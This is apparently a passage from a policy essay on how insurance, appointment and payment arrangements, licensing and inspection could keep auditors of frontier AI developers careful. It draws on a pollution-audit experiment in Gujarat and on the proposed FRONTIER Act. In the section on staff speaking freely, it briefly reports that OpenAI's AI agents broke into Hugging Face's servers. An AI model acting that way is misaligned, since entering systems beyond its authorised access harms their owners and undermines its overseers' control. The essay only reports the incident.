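The exclusions could be worse for auditors than for their clients. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A hospital would lose cover for one kind of claim among many. If the same words appeared in A's professional indemnity policy, which is supposed to cover careless work, A could lose cover for nearly every claim it is likely to face. A should read its policy before it signs reliance letters worth $25 million, and the lenders should ask to see the policy.

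Specialist insurers sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the AI system falls short of it. These policies are mainly for companies that use or sell AI systems, so an auditor would still need separate cover for its own mistakes. The largest developers can buy more cover, but not enough for the claims they face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover but faces lawsuits that could cost it billions.

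Insurers hold back partly because one flaw in a shared AI model could lead to claims on every policy at once. By contrast, an insurer that covers 1,000 warehouses expects only a few fires a year and can pay for them from the other warehouses' premiums. Insurers also have little information about how likely a typical failure is or how much it would cost. For one type of failure, false content produced by AI, CSIS lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

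The other obstacle is that insurers cannot see how a company uses AI or whether its safeguards exist. Auditors could help with this. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would make insurance for frontier AI possible, since insurers now have no trusted outside source on catastrophic risk. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs for this reason. But the bill's immunity for IVOs makes their reports less useful to insurers. If an insurer loses money in a catastrophe because it trusted a careless IVO, section 5(q) prevents it from recovering anything. An insurer would be sensible to give such a report less weight, or to hire its own inspectors.

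### Making insurers pay for bad judgments

The AI Frontiers essay argues that developers should not choose and pay their own verifiers, as they typically would under the leading IVO proposals. It proposes a much larger role for insurers: developers would have to carry liability insurance, so the insurer assessing the risk would lose money if its assessment were wrong.

This could work on the earlier figures. If D's insurer has written a $300 million policy and the chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000 each year, the insurer would pay an average of $300,000 a year in claims. That makes the extra $150,000 of testing worth paying for, although A would not have done it with only $25 million at stake. The insurer could hire A and tell it what to test, or charge D a higher premium until D had the tests done.

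An insurer with many customers may also care about harm that each customer ignores. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects neighboring houses. A company that insures the whole street gains from that added protection, even if the homeowner ignores it.

Insurance has the opposite effect if the insurer does not check how carefully the auditor works. Suppose A buys a $50 million policy with a $1 million deductible, the part of a claim that A must pay itself. If the premium is the same however carefully A works, carelessness costs A only $1,000 a year in the same example, compared with $50,000 without the policy. A law that made auditors buy insurance without making insurers inspect them could therefore help victims but make audits worse.

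Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. A 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. Insurers may also have helped to finance the criminals by paying ransoms. CSIS replies that cyber insurers had neither proper means of verification nor shared data on incidents, and that governments could build both for AI from the start. That is plausible, but AI is harder to inspect than a company's network, and an insurer competing for a large developer's business would still be tempted to ask fewer questions.

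The size of the market is a more immediate limit. If a law required D to have $1 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, the law would amount to a ban. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up the money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer and risk losing their investment if a defined catastrophe occurred.

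CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop above a layer of private insurance, drawing on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up such an arrangement for nuclear power. It warns that the comparison is imperfect because the nuclear law covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while a fault in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. A backstop could also make developers less cautious unless they paid for it.

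A legislature that wanted to start now could require the largest developers to carry about $300 million of insurance, roughly what OpenAI has reportedly bought. That would pay for less than a third of the smallest property loss the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. But it would put at stake twice the amount needed to make the extra testing worthwhile in the example.

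## Keeping auditors careful through appointment, payment and licensing

A bank lending to the toll road can discipline the auditor of the financial model without suing anyone. The bank helps choose the auditor and can refuse to lend if it distrusts the audit. The same banks lend to one project after another, so they will probably stop accepting letters from an auditor that misses too many errors.

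Developer D's 1,000 customers have much less influence over Auditor A. D chose A and pays its fee, and a customer that distrusts A can protest only by giving up a useful AI model. If a liability cap or immunity also removes most of the threat of damages, A's strongest financial incentive may be to keep D happy.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

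The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably made them up.

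The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the factories to new rules, which lasted two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers drew an auditor at random |
| Payment | The factory paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported |
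| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Engineering colleges that never audited these factories did the re-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

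To find out how honest audits were under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories where those rules still applied, without warning the auditors. Many of the false readings there were just below the legal limit. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better firms joining the experiment.

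The factories' average pollution also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's separate effect. They argue that each change depends on the others. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked its readings. Re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because the factory would still decide whether to rehire them. Neither change would help much if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

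Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that an auditor who had not been taking measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to start, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped.

### What the experiment can and cannot tell AI regulators

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. For AI, the re-checks are the hardest part to copy. A college can measure a chimney again and compare the two numbers, and a second tester could repeat 600 of A's 3,000 attempts to get past D's safeguards, if D kept the same version available. But nobody can find out in ten days whether a "low" rating for catastrophic risk was accurate. A re-check of that rating would only produce a second opinion, and a bonus for matching it might just teach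 auditors to guess what the other assessor will write.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the experiment than it could use. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, and only one employed biologists, a random draw could easily assign D a firm without the biologists its audit needs.

Even a truthful report may have little effect unless its reader has the power to act. Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or have its electricity cut off. Under the White House accord, the only reader the companies have promised is a committee of their own board, so more honest audits might change little. The researchers in Gujarat also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether a government could make the factories fund it.

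### Who could appoint and pay an AI auditor

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays | It is quick, and the contract can secure access | A lenient auditor is more likely to get the next job |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The developer cannot replace a critical auditor | The regulator may choose badly, or for political reasons |
| All developers pay into a pool, which pays the auditors | No developer can withhold an auditor's fee | Somebody has to set the right fee |
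| An insurer, lender or group of customers appoints | The appointer loses money if the audit is wrong | Customers may wait for others to pay |
| Auditors rotate, and staff wait before changing sides | Auditors are less likely to become too friendly with the developer | Expertise is scarce, and each new auditor has to start again |

The Illinois Act, the accord and the FRONTIER Act all let developers choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives in an appendix, and call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Until then, they would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardize contracts so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. A useful contract term would require D to disclose every auditor it approached and every audit it ended early. Otherwise, D could approach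 three firms and hire the one that seemed least worried.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's attorney general made rating agencies collect their fees upfront. D could pay A in advance too, which would stop D from withholding the fee after a bad result but not from hiring another auditor the next year.

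A pool would need to pay auditors a realistic fee. The one in Gujarat paid them nearly twice what factories had been paying. A flat fee would suit AI developers less well than factories, because one developer might have 14 routes to its AI model and another 140. The pool could instead pay for the hours each developer's audit reasonably needs, with the regulator approving the estimate.

If D's 1,000 customers each contributed $500, they could hire their own auditor for $500,000. But each customer would benefit from the audit whether or not it contributed, so many would probably leave the cost to the others. D's five lenders could coordinate much more easily. They could copy the arrangement for the toll road, in which the borrower pays the auditor but the banks have to agree to the choice.

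Rotating auditors seems weak by itself, since Gujarat already limited an auditor to three years at the same factory and still had widespread false reporting. American law requires a listed company's lead audit partner to change every five years but lets the company keep the same firm. For AI, changing the people seems more practical than changing the firm, because a new firm might need months to learn how D's systems work.

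Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. A tester who hopes to work for D next year has a reason to be lenient, and an engineer who has just left D might end up testing a filter she built. Desai raises the same concern about whole firms, because a firm that helped design a developer's controls should not judge them. Desai's remedies include disclosing commercial relationships before work begins and having the assessor's quality independently reviewed. These remedies are sensible, but established firms like Desai's could afford them more easily than new ones.

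Even an independent auditor can answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns that outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk or the harms that affect people most. Assigning the auditor at random would not widen a narrow legal question, such as whether D followed its own framework.

### Conflict rules in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer and its yearly compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the audit's result. The government would write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and require IVOs to report their funding and revenue. To get a licence, an applicant would also have to show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry".

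That would be difficult for a firm whose income comes from the industry. Suppose six developers are large enough to need an IVO, and A works for two of them, including D, for similar fees. Losing D would cost A about half of its income from the industry, even though A owns no shares in D. The bill would at least have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the IVOs' independence and what threatens it.

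Some conflicts do not fit a rule about financial interests. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four outside organisations to assess its work from inside the company, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A rejected offer is probably not a financial interest, and the refusal is some evidence of independence, but readers should still know about it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.

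### When an IVO would lose its licence

The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that:

- the IVO's plan for its assessments was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
- a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- AI models it had verified did not achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation;
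- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had not complied with its obligations under the bill.

An IVO could lose its licence over a failed AI model even if it had not been careless, which is stricter than negligence law. Its only defence is that it recommended an adequate remedy and the developer failed to carry it out.

That defence may not protect an IVO that corrects its own mistake. Suppose an IVO approves D's safeguards in March, discovers in July that they were inadequate and reports this at once, and D fixes them the same week. The safeguards were inadequate for four months, but not because D ignored any advice. On a literal reading, the IVO has no defence and must lose its licence for a failure it reported itself. An IVO that suspects an old mistake would have a strong reason not to investigate. The regulations should protect IVOs that correct honest mistakes promptly.

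### Whether revocation can replace damages

The threat of losing a licence can motivate an IVO only as much as the licence is worth. If A makes a profit of $2 million a year from this work, its licence is worth about $20 million at a 10% discount rate. In the earlier example, $150,000 of extra testing a year would remove a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe. If A would lose its licence only after a catastrophe, skipping the testing would cost it an average of $20,000 a year in lost licence value, so A would still be better off saving the $150,000.

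The answer changes if someone inspects A's work. Suppose inspectors examine one audit in five and have a 50% chance of noticing that A skipped the tests. A then has a 10% chance of losing a $20 million licence, an expected cost of $2 million. Even a 1% chance of losing the licence has an expected cost of $200,000, which is more than the tests cost. With regular inspections, the threat of revocation could therefore replace much of the incentive that damages provide. Gujarat's old system shows the danger of threatening revocation without inspecting auditors' work.

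A regulator may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty. In 2002 Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned, which reduced the five largest accounting firms to four. If there were only two IVOs and one lost its licence, the other might not have enough staff to assess every developer. Fines and bans on individuals would be easier to use, but the bill has no fines for IVOs. Its regulations could add corrective steps short of revocation.

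Revoking a licence also does not compensate a hospital or an injured commuter, and it would not discipline the bill's yearly compliance auditors, who don't need a licence.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002, decides who may audit listed companies, investigates audit firms and imposes fines. The law requires it to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine the files. Its funding comes from a levy paid mainly by listed companies, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

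These inspectors check whether the auditor did the work properly, whereas the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. An AI regulator would need to do both. A's files could show that it ran 300 attempts but reported 3,000. Repeating the attempts could show that A's graders had failed to recognise dangerous answers, even if the files were complete and accurate.

The FRONTIER Act contains some of the necessary powers. IVOs would have to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years, so officials could examine old work. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, although the bill does not specify whether a different IVO must do it. However, the bill sets no timetable for inspecting IVOs. Inspectors would also lack detailed auditing standards to apply, and in Illinois the limits on copying documents might leave them little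 documentation to review.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the auditors' quality. If AI companies provided most of the money, the analysts would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

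### Whether the developer's staff can speak freely

An auditor can be financially independent and still learn little if the developer's employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

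The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

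These statements don't settle who is right, and both could be partly true, because an employee could break an information policy while giving an investigator what it needs. In a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who supports AI whistleblowers, argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Nolan (2026) writes in another Fortune commentary, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An auditor's concern is narrower. Other employees may now answer its questions more cautiously, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

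The developer can also control what an auditor does with the answers. Apollo Research, another of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. The restriction may keep gossip out of the findings, but sometimes an employee's word is the only evidence. When Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms, the logs were off too, so an auditor who heard about the gap from an engineer might have struggled to prove it.

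Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent either. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit takes no fee, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In the arrangement's favour, Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

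OpenAI has also tried to shape how assessors work more generally by publishing seven principles for them, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the auditor should be able to set a deadline. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme inside OpenAI falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Its chief executive had pledged access like that of an employee.

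The FRONTIER Act would give compliance auditors and IVOs a right of access to a developer's personnel, but A could put more useful protections in its contract with D. A should choose whom to interview and meet them without their managers present. D should tell its staff in writing what they may share, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. If D dismisses somebody A has interviewed, A should be free to disclose that in its report, along with D's explanation.
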